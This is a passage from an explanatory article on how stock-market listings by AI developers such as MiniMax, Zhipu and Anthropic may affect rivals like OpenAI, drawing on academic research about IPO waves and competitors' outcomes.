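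Investors rewarded MiniMax even though its losses were larger than Zhipu's relative to revenue. In 2024, MiniMax lost $465 million, about 15 times its revenue of $30.5 million, while Zhipu lost between nine and ten times its revenue. But MiniMax was growing quickly. Its revenue reached $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, already 75% more than in all of 2024 (Caixin Global, 2026). Nearly three-quarters of that revenue came from app subscriptions and purchases.

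MiniMax's shares kept rising, and by early June they had more than quadrupled since their debut, making the company worth about $33.6 billion, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). By then, MiniMax and Zhipu were both preparing second listings in mainland China, and Zhipu had again started first.

Zhipu and MiniMax raised about $1.2 billion between them, roughly 1% of what Anthropic raised in November, so investors could easily afford to buy shares in both. Zhipu also listed only one day before MiniMax, which left it no time to spend its money or hire anyone in between. Their listings therefore can't show what a lead of six months or more is worth.

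### Listing because a rival might

A company may have to join a race to go public even if it would rather not. *IPO waves, product market competition, and the going public decision* (Chemmanur and He, 2011) models an industry with two private companies, one more productive than the other. In the model, going public is expensive, but a company that does so gets cheaper capital and can take customers from a rival that stays private.

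Suppose listing costs each company $2 billion. If only one lists, it takes $5 billion of profit from the other, and if both list, neither takes anything. The table gives each company's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

| | B stays private | B lists |
|---|---|---|
| A stays private | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +3 |
| A lists | A: +3, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Company A does $3 billion better by listing, whatever B decides, and the same is true for B. Both therefore list, even though neither needs the money, and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had stayed private. If listing alone won a company only $1 billion from its rival, the $2 billion cost of listing would outweigh the gain and both would stay private.

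In the full model, companies also choose when to go public. They know that their industry may soon become much more productive, which would give the stronger company a reason to invest more than it can afford from its own cash. They compete for customers twice, once before they learn whether productivity has risen and once after. A company that lists early can take customers in both rounds, but it pays for an IPO that it may not need.

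Chemmanur and He's 2008 draft describes five possible outcomes. In one, both companies are already very productive and the possible improvement is large, so both list early. In another, one company is much more productive than the other, so it lists early while the weaker one waits to see whether the improvement arrives. The latter looks rather like 2026, when Anthropic went ahead and OpenAI, with its much larger losses, put off its IPO.

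However, the model assumes without proof that a listing wins customers. The draft lists credibility, hiring and acquisitions as possible ways, the same benefits that commentators expected Anthropic to gain. The draft's main example is also less convincing now. It describes how Palm and Handspring, two makers of handheld computers that went public in 2000, took so much of the market that even Microsoft retreated. Palm bought Handspring three years later, and smartphones then made both companies' devices obsolete.

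Chemmanur and He tested the model's predictions on 6,647 IPOs. They compared companies by their return on assets, which is yearly profit as a percentage of everything the company owns, and adjusted for industry, date and other differences. The average return was 5%. Companies among the first 25% to list in a wave of IPOs had a return 2.3 percentage points higher than those among the last 25%. Companies that listed alongside eight others in their industry had a return 1.1 points lower than those that listed alongside one.

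Early listing may not have caused the higher profits. In the model, more productive companies have more reason to list early, so they would lead the wave and earn more afterwards even if investors and customers did not care which companies listed first. The draft quotes a Harvard case study in which an investor says the best biotechnology companies tended to go public first. Anthropic fits this pattern, because its better accounts were one reason it could list in 2026 and would have made it more profitable than OpenAI whatever OpenAI had done.

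A study of private drug developers gives more direct evidence that companies respond to each other's IPOs. The developers were more likely to start or speed up an IPO after a competitor listed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?* (2021). The effect was stronger where competition was greater. It came mainly from companies developing drugs for the same kinds of illness, and much less from companies that already sold competing products.

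AI developers also compete through research, so one might have expected OpenAI to hurry to go public. It reportedly did at first, but slowed down within weeks of Anthropic's draft filing. The drug study describes an average tendency, and OpenAI had its own reasons to wait.

### Do competitors lose when a company lists?

*The New Game in Town* (2010), by Hung-Chia Hsu, Adam Reed and Jörg Rocholl, examines how IPOs affected competitors that were already listed. The competitors' share prices fell when a large IPO in their industry went ahead and rose when a company withdrew one. Their operating results also got worse after a completed IPO.

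Other companies' share prices rose when an IPO in their industry was withdrawn, which helps rule out the explanation that investors simply took IPO announcements as a sign that the industry was overpriced. Hsu and colleagues concluded that listing makes a company a stronger competitor, partly because it has more money to invest and partly because reputable banks have vouched for it. But a withdrawn IPO also leaves investors with fewer similar shares to buy, which could raise prices without any change in competition, as Braun and Larrain's work on emerging markets suggests.

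*Identifying An IPO's Impact on Rival Firms* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2016) reports that Hsu and colleagues studied 134 large IPOs and found that the rest of the industry lost only 0.5% to 1% of its market value within days. The average loss over the longer term was just under 2%. Hsu and colleagues defined industries broadly, so many of the companies they counted as rivals may have competed only loosely with the company going public.

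Matthew Spiegel and Heather Tookes, finance professors at Yale, doubted that the IPOs had caused the damage. Companies may go public because they expect their industry to become less profitable for other reasons. Spiegel and Tookes compare such an IPO to a "canary in the coal mine" in a summary of an early draft of *An IPO's Impact on Rival Firms* (2014).

To separate the two explanations, they built a model of companies that spend money to win each other's customers. In the 2016 draft, they started with 3,299 American IPOs from 1983 to 2012, all in industries with at most 50 competitors, and got usable estimates for 741 to 855 of them. The model assumes that industry-wide changes affect every company in the same proportion. Suppose the competitors' results imply that profit per customer will fall by 15% across the industry. If the IPO has made the newly listed company stronger at the others'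 expense, its own profit per customer should hold up better than that.

The newly listed companies did no better than the model predicted. To check that the test could detect an advantage, Spiegel and Tookes added artificial gains of 1% to 3% to these companies' results and reran it. The test detected the gains in profit all 12 times and the gains in company value 10 of 12 times.

The industries themselves had changed. In the typical industry, profit per unit of market share eventually fell by 10% to 20%, and customers became three to four times easier to lure away. Before the IPO, a company that stopped spending on customers would have taken about 17 quarters to lose half of them, compared with about five afterwards. Companies cut this spending in response, so their market value hardly changed.

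Spiegel and Tookes also ask why competitors let an IPO happen if it does them so much harm. In the typical industry, the largest company was more than 20 times the size of the one going public. If the largest company expected the IPO to reduce its value by 2%, it could have bought the smaller company, lost almost 40% of the purchase price and still been better off.

The draft of Spiegel and Tookes's *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* concludes that IPOs predict changes in an industry but do not cause them. The published version (2020) is more cautious. It still attributes most of the changes to industry-wide trends, but also finds some "competitive" IPOs in which the new company gained at its rivals' expense.

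Anthropic's IPO could be one of these exceptions. Most companies in the research had market shares of well under 1% when they listed. According to Jay Ritter's figures, cited in the 2016 draft, the typical newly listed company had yearly sales of $47 million and was worth $178 million, in 2005 dollars. Anthropic was worth thousands of times as much and already had more revenue than OpenAI, so a small improvement in its position could cost OpenAI billions of dollars in sales. No one could buy Anthropic to prevent its IPO.

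The model also suits mature industries better than growing ones, because it assumes that companies can't enlarge the market by spending more. A refrigerator maker with a better product mostly takes sales from other refrigerator makers. Anthropic and OpenAI both increased their revenue by almost half in a single quarter of 2026, so one company's new customers didn't necessarily come from the other.

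Even so, a common trend could plausibly explain much of what happened to the two companies in 2026. Demand for AI and the cost of computing were rising for both, and they announced their draft filings a week apart. If OpenAI's profit margins suffer in 2027, the ease of switching between similar models may be a bigger cause than Anthropic's listing. Spiegel and Tookes found that companies go public earlier, with smaller market shares, when customers are about to become less loyal. They suggest that secrecy is worth less to a company once its products resemble its competitors'.

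### Competitors that are short of money

Henry (2023), in *The competitive effects of IPOs on industry rivals*, applied Bernstein's Nasdaq method to the competitors of companies that had filed for an IPO. Three years later, competitors on average had no lower sales growth, profit margins or market value relative to their assets, though averages can hide large differences between strong and weak competitors.

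Competitors with little cash or a lot of debt grew more slowly than similar companies, earned less on their sales, invested less and added fewer staff. A newly listed company can use the money it raises to expand, and a competitor that cannot raise its own has no way to respond.

This result is probably most relevant to OpenAI, which depends on outside money far more than most companies. OpenAI looks more like Henry's average competitor than his weak ones while its cash lasts, which should be through 2027. But its difficulty in filling the autumn round suggests that its position could change quickly.

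OpenAI can also still go public itself, an option that the companies in most of these studies had already used. If it lists in the first half of 2027, it will gain access to the stock market only a few months after Anthropic, which will have had little time to build data centres with its $117.6 billion. A delay into 2028 would be more dangerous, because OpenAI would be running down its cash while Anthropic could sell more shares.
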